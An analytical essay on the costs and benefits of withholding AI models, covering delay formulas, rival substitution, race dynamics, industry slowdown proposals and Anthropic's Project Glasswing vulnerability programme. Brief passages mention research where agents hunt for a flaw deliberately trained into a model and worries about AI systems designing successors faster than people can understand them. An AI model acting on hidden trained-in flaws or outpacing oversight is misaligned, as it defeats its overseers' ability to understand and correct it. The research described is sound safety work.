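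The Philippines approved a genetically modified rice for commercial growing in 2021. TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears* reports that an appeals court later revoked the permit, citing conflicting scientific views, and barred cultivation until government agencies submitted proof of safety. Nobody yet knows whether the rice improves vitamin A levels in ordinary communities, and nobody can find out while those communities cannot grow it.

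### Self-driving cars

Kalra, who had calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove their safety, later worked with David Groves to estimate how waiting for safer ones would affect road deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (2017) compares allowing the cars on sale once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* reports that the earlier introduction could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Waiting did not reduce long-run deaths in any of the futures Kalra and Groves modelled, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

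This assumes that somebody knows when the cars have become 10% safer. By the method in Kalra's earlier work, the cars would have to drive more than 20 billion miles to have a 50% chance of demonstrating that improvement through fewer deaths. A regulator applying the 10% rule with less evidence could easily allow cars that were more dangerous than human drivers. Early crashes might also turn the public against the technology, in which case a slower start could save more lives.

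The model can now be compared with a large driving record. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published data on more than 270 million miles in five American metropolitan areas through June 2026. It reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

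On injuries, the cars have far exceeded the 10% threshold. Waymo made the comparison itself, but Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review and that federal authorities receive the crash data. It also notes that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Deaths are still too rare to measure well, since at the national rate human drivers would be involved in only about three over that distance.

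Waymo's record suggests that holding its cars back now would cause many avoidable injuries. It is weaker support for selling self-driving cars to everybody as soon as they are 10% safer than human drivers, because Waymo was more cautious: it kept control of its own fleet and collected data as it expanded from city to city.

### A formula for the cost of a delay

The same calculation can be applied to any withheld technology. Let *B* be the benefit it would bring each year, *T* the length of the delay in years, and *u* the part of the benefit that users could not get from products already available. The loss is then

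*L* = *B* × *T* × *u*.

Suppose regulators took Waymo's cars off the road for a year. Waymo (2026) had reported 220 million miles up to the end of March, so the fleet covered about 50 million miles in the following three months, a rate of 200 million a year. Its record implies about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles, so *B* is about 620 crashes avoided each year. *T* is one year. If a tenth of the passengers would take a train or another company's equally safe driverless taxi instead, *u* is 0.9. The ban would then cause about 560 extra injury crashes.

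This counts only the benefit lost, so an assessor has to separately estimate any harm that the delay prevents and compare the two. *B* should also include protection against other dangers, such as software flaws that defenders would have found with a withheld AI model.

The earlier cases show how each part of the formula can be misjudged. Peltzman's estimate of *B* assumed that buyers knew which drugs worked. For thalidomide, *u* was small because other sedatives were available. The dispute over Golden Rice is largely about *T*, which should include only the time that withholding adds. No benefits are lost when permission is refused for a product that is unfinished or that nobody would have launched.

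*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) studied why organisations abandon AI systems, using published literature, an incident database and a survey of practitioners. It found that the reasons were often unrelated to ethics. Some systems perform too poorly or cost too much, and others have no willing customers. The paper also cites research in which members of the public feared losing potential benefits if developers did not build certain AI tools. Some of those tools might never have delivered these benefits anyway.

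### What one AI model adds

The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 how much Americans gain from generative AI. They asked people to choose between keeping access for a month and giving it up for various sums of money. Users valued a month's access at $98 on average. Across about 82 million American users, that came to roughly $97 billion for 2024, and the figure has probably risen since.

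Only part of this sum is lost when a developer withholds one model. Suppose OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra delayed a new model by six weeks. If American consumers had lost all the benefits of AI in that time, the loss would have been about $11 billion. But they still had GPT-6 Astra and its competitors. If those models supplied 95% of the benefit, *u* was 0.05 and the loss was about $560 million. Nobody has measured *u* for this model. At 0.01 the loss would be about $110 million, and at 0.2 about $2.2 billion. These figures leave out businesses and other countries.

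*u* also varies between users. Someone who wants help with a letter loses little if the newest model is withheld, but *u* is close to 1 for a task that older models cannot do at all. One such task was taking over the UK institute's simulated network, which GPT-5.6 Sol could not do. A large jump in capability therefore tends to increase both the benefit lost by withholding a model and the marginal risk of releasing it, sometimes because the same skill is both useful and dangerous.

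Medicine provides some of the clearest evidence of benefit. In a study published in 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, gave some clinicians an assistant based on GPT-4o and followed 39,849 patient visits. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant. Patients in the two groups did not report significantly different outcomes. GPT-4o was no longer OpenAI's most capable model, so the clinics had lacked a well-designed assistant rather than access to the latest models, and they would have lost little if the next model had been withheld.

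Many of AI's medical benefits come from systems other than frontier models. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read mammograms found 29% more breast cancers than those who did not, with 44% less reading work. The AI was a specialised image-reading product, and hospitals could keep using it if developers withheld every new language model.

In science and engineering, a developer can obtain some of a model's benefits by using it internally. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to improve algorithms. It found a better way to assign work to Google's data centres, which recovers about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. Google had been using that method for over a year before the announcement, while outside researchers could not use the system. Withholding a model from the public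 also lets the developer decide which problems to use it on first.

The largest claims about lost benefits concern AI in general, as when the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts the people who will die while advanced AI is delayed. Holding back one model affects those benefits only if it also delays later models. This could happen if the developer needs revenue from one model to build the next, or learns how to improve the next by watching people use the current one. But if the developer keeps training and releases a better model two months later, the effect on a cure still ten years away may be very small.

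### Benefits that arrive slowly

New models can change how people work long before they change the results. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research on software development by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads. Writing code is one step in making software, and people still have to decide what to build, check it and persuade others to use it.

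McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* finds that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and found in 2025 that AI chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time but had no measurable effect on wages or hours.

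None of these measures captures the whole benefit. Company earnings don't show that a student understands a chemistry lesson better, and they may not reflect a firm's savings if competition leads it to lower its prices. Still, these measures are a good reason to doubt estimates that multiply a model's test scores by the size of the economy.

Delaying a technology causes a loss even if its benefits eventually arrive. Suppose the annual benefit is 10 in the first year and rises by 10 each year until it levels off at 100 in the tenth. If the technology launches a year late and adoption follows the same path, people are worse off by 10 in each of the first ten years. The total loss is 100, a full year of benefits at the mature level, even though the first year's benefit would have been only 10. Discounting at 3% a year reduces the loss to about 85.

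The loss is smaller if users can catch up. In the same example, if the delayed technology returns to its original path by the third year, the total loss is only 20. Catching up is fairly likely with AI models, because a company can train its staff and reorganise its work with an existing model, then switch when a better one appears. Successors also replace models within months, so a single model rarely reaches mature use. Catching up is harder if every developer stops, or if the withheld model is the first that can do a job. Catching up also cannot reverse some losses, such as the death of a patient during the delay.

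### Who bears the loss

The revenue a developer loses by withholding a model is a poor measure of what society loses. Suppose a customer would value the withheld model at $50 a month and values a competitor's model at $45. Each costs $20 a month, and running costs are negligible. If the first developer withholds its model, the customer buys the competitor's instead. The developer loses $20 a month, the competitor gains $20, and the customer is worse off by $5. Society therefore loses $5 a month, a quarter of the developer's lost revenue.

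If there were no competitor, the customer would lose $30 a month, the developer would still lose $20, and society would lose $50. Revenue can therefore overstate the loss when there are good substitutes and understate it when there are none. Collis and Brynjolfsson's estimate of $97 billion for American users was more than ten times what the main developers earned from generative AI in the country that year.

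The developer's investors and staff lose revenue, and they know roughly how much. Users lose too, some more than others. A large company can usually pay for the best available substitute or negotiate early access, while a small clinic may have neither the money nor the contacts. People who were never customers also lose, such as a pedestrian hit by a human driver because a safer car was not on the road.

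Some technologies have no commercial developer to object to a refusal on the users' behalf. Wesseler and Zilberman assume in their model that the developer of Golden Rice provides it free, so the developer loses no sales if a regulator refuses it. They estimate that the loss falls mainly on children in poor families, who have much less influence over a regulator than a company defending its revenue.

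## Does withholding matter if competitors deploy?

When a developer withholds a model, some of its customers buy a competitor's instead. This reduces the benefit lost, but it also reduces the harm avoided, because criminals can use the competitor's model too. Developers often argue that "if we do not, someone else will". This argument holds only if a substitute will arrive soon, it will be at least as dangerous as the withheld model, and withholding will not change what anyone else does.

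### The arithmetic of replacement

Let *r* be the probability that a rival would supply the same thing to the same people. Let *H* be the harm that deployment would cause and *B* the benefit. Withholding then avoids harm of (1 − *r*)*H* and gives up benefit of (1 − *r*)*B*, so its net value is

(1 − *r*)(*H* − *B*).

Suppose *H* is 100 and *B* is 60. With no rival, withholding is worth 40. If *r* is 0.8, withholding avoids only 20 of the harm and gives up 12 of the benefit, so it is worth 8. It remains a net gain for any *r* below 1, and when *r* is 1 the public fares equally badly either way. A developer that expects its model to do more harm than good therefore can't justify a release just by pointing to a rival. By the same arithmetic, the case for releasing a model that does more good than harm is weaker if a rival would supply the benefits anyway.

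The argument probably sounds more convincing inside a company than outside it, because the company loses at least as much revenue when a rival deploys instead.

*r* also depends on how long the developer withholds the model. Suppose the harm would build up evenly over a year, and an equivalent model is certain to arrive after four months. Withholding for the whole year avoids four months of harm, so *r* is two-thirds. Withholding for only three months avoids all the harm from those months, so *r* is zero.

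### How a rival can reverse the decision

Replacement by a rival can reduce the benefit of withholding so much that another effect determines the better choice. For example, the rival's model may be more dangerous. Suppose it brings the same benefit of 60 but does harm of 150. With *r* at 0.8, the expected result of withholding is 0.8 × (60 − 150), or −72. The expected result of deploying is −40 if everyone uses the developer's model instead of the rival's, so deploying is better by 32. On these numbers, deploying is better whenever the rival's model is more than 10% more harmful than the developer's.

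But the developer's model has to displace the rival's. If only a tenth of the rival's users would switch, the expected result of deploying is −76, and withholding is better by 4. Displacement may be high for uses that lead to accidents, since ordinary customers tend to choose the better or cheaper product. It is probably close to zero for deliberate misuse, because a criminal will choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards, even when a safer one is available.

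A developer that falls behind may also lose influence over the rest of the industry. In the earlier example with an equally dangerous rival, withholding is worth 8. Suppose the developer has a 30% chance of persuading the industry to adopt a safeguard that would prevent harm of 200, and withholding would cut that chance to 25%. The lost influence would then add 10 to expected harm, so deploying would be better by 2. If the chance fell only to 27%, the added harm would be 6, and withholding would still be better.

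| Case (*r* = 0.8) | Deploy | Withhold | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival equally dangerous | −40 | −32 | Withhold |
| Rival 50% more dangerous, all its users switch | −40 | −72 | Deploy |
| Rival 50% more dangerous, a tenth of its users switch | −76 | −72 | Withhold |
| Rival equally dangerous, influence worth 10 lost | −40 | −42 | Deploy |

Anthropic's strategy, which its chief executive Dario Amodei calls a "Race to the Top", relies on influence of this kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, but accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*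 that Anthropic draws its rivals into racing on both safety and speed, and that the safety gains don't justify the added speed if even the best current safety practice is far from adequate.

Nobody has measured the five percentage points in the example above, and a developer that wants to release can easily persuade itself that they exist. Withholding might also increase a developer's influence by showing that it will give up money for safety.

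### How soon substitutes arrive

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models of any kind. The UK's AISI put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind American ones.

The leading American companies can be much closer to each other. By May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched the April score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated company networks. Anthropic was still withholding Mythos from general release. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, Amodei later wrote that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

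These figures make the first premise plausible for most capabilities, but they do not show that an equivalent product exists for every purpose. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) defines a substitute as adequate only for a specified capability. For instance, a model might match another at finding software flaws but not at breaking into a network unaided. Even the equal scores on The Last Ones came from only ten attempts each, and the newer checkpoint of Mythos did twice as well.

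A published model is also not immediately useful to everyone. Commey points out that someone who needs a lot of computing power to run it has effective access only once they also have the computers. Attackers and defenders may therefore wait different lengths of time, which an average lag does not show.

The number of rivals matters as well as their speed. Commey's model assumes that each route to a substitute has a constant chance of success per month and that the routes are independent, so their rates add up. If one rival would take 12 months on average, there is about a 39% chance of a substitute within six months. With three such rivals, the first substitute would take four months on average, and the chance of one within six months would be about 78%. Real rivals buy similar chips and read the same research, so they are not independent, and having three of them raises the chance by less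 than this.

All the measured lags also come from a period when leading developers were releasing their models. They show how quickly followers catch up when they can study the leader's products, which may be quite different from how quickly they would build the same thing without that access.

### Whether withholding slows rivals down

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind another to reduce wind resistance. They can train on an American model's answers, copy methods that American companies have proven, and use similar training data at lower cost. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help, Chinese developers would be about 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven. If American companies held each new model for an extra six months before release, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. The gap between the two countries'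 best models might stay the same or even widen, because American companies would still be building new ones.

This objection to the third premise is important but limited. ChinaTalk's figures are estimates for a situation nobody has observed. Followers need only one good model to copy, so they would lose little unless almost all the leading developers delayed together. They could also still use stolen secrets and published research. Withholding does much less to slow a rival doing its own research at the same level. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within weeks of Anthropic's announcement, too soon for it to have depended much on studying Mythos Preview.

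A developer that stops training would give up more of its lead than one that only withholds finished models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites estimates from the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped altogether. Catching up would take longer than the current lag because the rival would have to make more of the discoveries itself.

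### Marginal risk

Assessors usually account for substitutes by measuring only the added, or marginal, risk. Commey credits Kapoor and colleagues with the argument that assessors must compare an open model with its substitutes. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues ask assessors to name a specific threat, establish how serious it already is and how well existing defences work, and only then look for evidence that the model makes it worse. They also ask assessors to consider how easily people could defend against the new risk, and to state their assumptions.

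Comparing a model's answers with information that is already available can prevent people from overestimating its risk. If a model explains how to make a poison that library books already describe, its answer sounds alarming but adds almost no risk. Anthropic made the same argument when it objected to the GAO's chatbot tests.

Marginal risk is a less reliable guide when the substitutes are other developers' models. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models ready, and each expects the other to release. Each concludes that its own release would add no risk, so both release. By that reasoning, neither company caused any of the resulting harm, even though they could have prevented all of it if both had withheld their models.

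Small increases can also accumulate. Suppose a rule lets a developer release a model that raises the existing risk by up to 10%, and each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. After five releases at the limit, the risk is 61% higher than at the start, and after 20 it is almost seven times as high, even though every release complied with the rule. A developer can avoid this by also limiting total risk, or by keeping the baseline fixed at a past date.

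### What developers' policies say about rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the change to its requirements did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

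Earlier versions of Anthropic's counterpart, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contained a similar exception that applied if a competitor passed a danger threshold without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 version went further and dropped a pledge to pause development whenever Anthropic's own safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It can still do more than the policy requires, as it did when it delayed a training run later that year.

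OpenAI's clause is the narrower of the two because it applies only after a rival has released something. By then *r* is known, at least for that capability. A condition based on who is in the lead can apply before any substitute exists. If every company adopted such a condition, at most one would have to pause, because only one can have a significant lead. If the top two were level, as Anthropic and OpenAI roughly were on The Last Ones, no company would have to pause.

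In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined 12 developers' policies and found that several measured risk relative to competitors. They warn that this could weaken standards across the industry over time. They also found that most of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a developer had broken its policy.

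### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of how competition affects caution. In the model, several teams race to build a powerful AI system, and only the winner matters.

1. Each team has a capability somewhere between 0 and *μ*, set by chance, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1.
2. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The highest score wins.
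3. The winner's level of safety is the probability that no disaster follows.
4. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. The number *e*, also between 0 and 1, stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

Take two teams that know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The follower can win only by choosing safety slightly below *s* − Δ, which is then roughly what winning is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It prefers to lose when *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to

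*s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore be only as careful as its lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the chance of disaster is 80%. If the enmity is 0.5, the chance is 60%, and if it is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because the best two tend to be closer together. The average lead is a third of *μ* with two teams and a sixth of *μ* with five. When *μ* is larger, skill counts for more compared with cutting corners, so leads are bigger and the race is safer.

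Public information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous, because teams take fewer precautions when they know the race is close. With two teams, complete enmity and *μ* equal to 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% if both capabilities are public, but 50% if neither team knows its own or the other's. Publishing capability scores could therefore do harm in a race, even though the public needs them for other reasons. Publishing proof of precautions, however, can reassure a rival that it need not drop its own.

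The model omits several features of real competition. Developers release many systems, so they can respond to what the others did last time, and more than one of them can succeed. Customers also pay for reliable products, so safety does not always slow a company down. Finally, teams in the model cannot make binding agreements. If they could, two teams that both feared disaster would often do better by agreeing on a high level of safety than by racing.

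### Calls to slow down together

The strongest reply to the argument that competitors will deploy anyway is to get them to wait too. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily stop frontier development so that society and safety research could catch up (Quartz, 2026). In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. One purpose would be to deal with AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand them.

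Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all of them might prefer that everyone slow down. An agreement can solve this problem only if each company can check that the others are keeping to it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei proposes three steps. The first is checking, for which frontier companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the problems that researchers needed to study, but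 that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observes that this step lets others see what Anthropic does but does not slow the company down.

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported versions of the proposal within hours. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk of xAI qualified his support, saying that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not address accidents during training or models that speed up the building of their successors.

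One objection to slowing down is that China would take the lead. Amodei accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down, and he wants tighter export controls to preserve that lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian found that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. If the only answer is "larger", the condition for slowing down will never be met. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese response was also hostile, calling the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

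A great deal of money is also at stake. Axios reported in July that about 40% of the value of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI.

Another objection is that the companies calling for limits would profit from them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would crush new companies, which cannot afford to comply, and protect Anthropic from open-weight competitors. The concern is fair for rules that cost every company the same amount. It applies less to limits that affect only the few companies at the frontier, although those companies would still welcome fewer challengers.

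A company may be free to withhold a model by itself, but competition law may prevent it from agreeing with its competitors that they will all do so. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that American courts could treat a promise between rivals to develop more slowly as an illegal agreement to restrict output, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026).

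### What had changed by December 2026

Evaluation was the first part of the plan to get under way. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and METR began assessing Anthropic's models and practices in October. But thezvi says that neither company has given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. Governments took smaller steps. The United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and a voluntary White House accord encouraged more companies to accept evaluators. In November, *AI #196* reported that OpenAI had also proposed a common measure of progress, based on how well its models predict text during early training. Companies would need such a measure to agree on a speed limit.

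They had not agreed on one by the end of November, when Amodei was still outlining what a law might contain, but Anthropic acted on its own. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the company postponed pre-training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. It also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei said the delay had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's systems.

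Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training date, so outsiders cannot confirm that the company postponed anything. An outright invention is unlikely, though, because Anthropic had told investors about a similar delay in October, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The company had released two new models on 9 November, so its customers may hardly have noticed the pause.

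Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. He calls the 14-day wait an experiment and may lengthen it, but the difference gives a rough idea of how much more caution a company will accept when its rivals must do the same.

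## Can withholding a model leave people less safe?

Even if every developer agreed to wait, the wait could make people less safe, because a model that creates one danger may reduce another. The harm from delayed risk reduction is hard to count because it consists of attacks and accidents that somebody could have prevented with the model.

Withholding a model does the most harm when the danger it could help people guard against continues in the meantime. If attackers get a similar model elsewhere and defenders do not, withholding gives the attackers an advantage. If neither side has one, the delay may do little harm, and defenders can use the time to prepare.

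### Evidence from software, medicine and safety research

The best evidence that a model can protect people comes from software, where engineers have already fixed hundreds of flaws with the help of one the public could not use.

Medical countermeasures are at a much earlier stage. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub reported that a team of AI agents based on GPT-4o, which was already on general release, had designed 92 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against the virus that causes COVID-19. Two bound better to recent variants in the laboratory, but the study did not test whether either would protect a patient. More recently, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the model of that name, which is available only to vetted users, scored 85.1% on designing proteins that attach to a chosen target. Claude Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, scored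 82.6% with its safeguards switched off. The restricted model therefore added little on this test, although Opus 5.5's safeguards may block some of the same work for ordinary customers. The idea that frontier models will greatly speed up the development of vaccines or drugs in an epidemic is still a projection.

Models can also help with research on AI safety. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether agents built on the company's Claude models could identify a flaw that the researchers had deliberately trained into another model. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. A developer can still use a withheld model for this kind of work, but outside safety researchers cannot. Nobody has yet shown that AI will enable safety research to keep pace with AI development.

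### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Willison (2026) noted that day that the model was general-purpose, but that Anthropic thought it so good at finding software flaws that the industry needed time to prepare. The company gave it to selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme. This was a defender-first window, a period in which selected defenders have a model before its wider release.

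The programme's home page, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, lists 11 outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to groups working on open-source software security.

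Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) says the partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. A bank used the model to help detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Anthropic kept most details secret because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, so outsiders could not check the total.

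The browser Firefox is the best-documented case. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) quotes the announcement by Firefox's maker, Mozilla. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. With an early version of Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, released in April. According to the news site PPC Land, Mozilla rated 180 of them high-severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

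Mozilla said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* concludes that the model's advantage was speed. The new model may also account for only part of the rise from 22 to 271 bugs. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also credits other AI models, and PPC Land reports that tools for running the code and reproducing each suspected bug had made false alarms much easier to remove. Still, Firefox users are safer because Mozilla had the model in the spring. If Anthropic had withheld it from Mozilla too, many of those flaws would probably have stayed in the browser longer.

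### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Mozilla has paid staff to repair its browser, but much open-source software is maintained by volunteers, who have struggled to keep up. Anthropic has used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search this software for vulnerabilities, and publishes a running count of those it reports. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

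| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known repairs | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known repair doubled, but the number without one tripled. The reports came from a much larger pool of 37,966 suspected flaws, most of which no person had checked. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. The true number of repairs may be somewhat higher than the 629 known, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write the repairs.

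Critics have questioned the quality of the findings and Anthropic's account of them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the company's records almost five months into the programme. Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, but the software's maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws. Anthropic claimed 421 repairs in its summary, but its detailed list showed 202. The lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five reports and found that one described a real vulnerability. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. He accepts that AI tools are very useful for finding them.

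VulnCheck also worries that attackers will discover some of the unreported flaws before Anthropic reports them. That risk would exist without Glasswing, because the flaws were already there. But a company that knows about thousands of flaws and reports them slowly is withholding information that defenders could use, even if it has good reasons to check its findings first.

Others suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger of Mythos Preview to advertise the model. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) describes a debate over whether the model was a turning point for hacking or a fairly normal improvement. The Firefox repairs are good evidence that the model was useful, but they don't show that a general release would have been disastrous.

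### Who was left out, and what came next

The first partners were mostly large American technology companies. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and acknowledged that the first group had included too few from sectors such as power, water and healthcare. The company estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing's roughly 200 members were at most about one in a thousand of these.

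Many of the others benefited indirectly. When a partner repairs a web browser or an operating system, everyone who installs the update is safer. But a repair to Firefox doesn't fix the booking system that a contractor wrote for a hospital ten years ago, and the hospital might also be the easier target.

Later in June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted users and Fable 5, which had safeguards against dangerous uses, to everybody else. The US government then suspended access to both under its export-control powers. It later allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Meanwhile, defenders who had built their work around the model had lost it with little warning, which is a risk of relying on a model that somebody else controls.

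Access has since become wider and cheaper. Security teams can apply to use Mythos 5.2, which costs about a third as much per token as Mythos Preview did. The public can use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards that block or limit risky requests.

It is unclear whether the defender-first window prevented many attacks. Anthropic's running count covers flaws and repairs, not break-ins, and other developers released capable models during the same months. A fair test would compare attacks on software partners had searched for flaws with attacks on similar software they had not searched.

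### When attackers find a substitute first

Commey's model of substitutes also covers who loses most from withholding. Well-resourced attackers, such as spies and organised criminals, may be able to steal a model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign equivalent, but a volunteer maintainer often cannot. Still assuming a constant monthly chance of finding a substitute, Commey shows that withholding gives these attackers a relative advantage if and only if they find one faster than defenders do.

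In his illustrative baseline, attackers take about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute for the withheld model, and defenders take about 1.43. After a year of withholding, an attacker would have a 61% chance of having a substitute, and a defender 50%. If the developer had published the model at the start, both would have had it. Publication therefore adds 39 percentage points to the attacker's chance and 50 to the defender's.

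This doesn't prove publication is better. Opportunistic criminals, who lack the skill to find a substitute, would gain almost the full benefit of a public release. One attacker may also do more damage than one defender can prevent. Different numbers can also favor withholding. If defenders took eight months on average and attackers took five years, publication would add 82 percentage points to the attacker's chance within a year and only 22 to the defender's.

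A defender-first window tries to help defenders without giving the model to everyone else. It succeeds if defenders turn their access into working protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let *μ* be the rate at which defenders do this, *λ* the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and *τ* the length of the window in years. The chance of success is

*μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)).

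The fraction is the chance that defenders finish before attackers if neither faces a deadline. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Suppose that, on average, defenders take two years (*μ* = 0.5) and attackers take three months (*λ* = 4), and that the window lasts a year. The chance of success is then 0.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)), or about 0.11. Extending the window to two years hardly changes this, because attackers usually find a substitute within the first few months. Halving the defenders' average time raises the chance to about 0.20.

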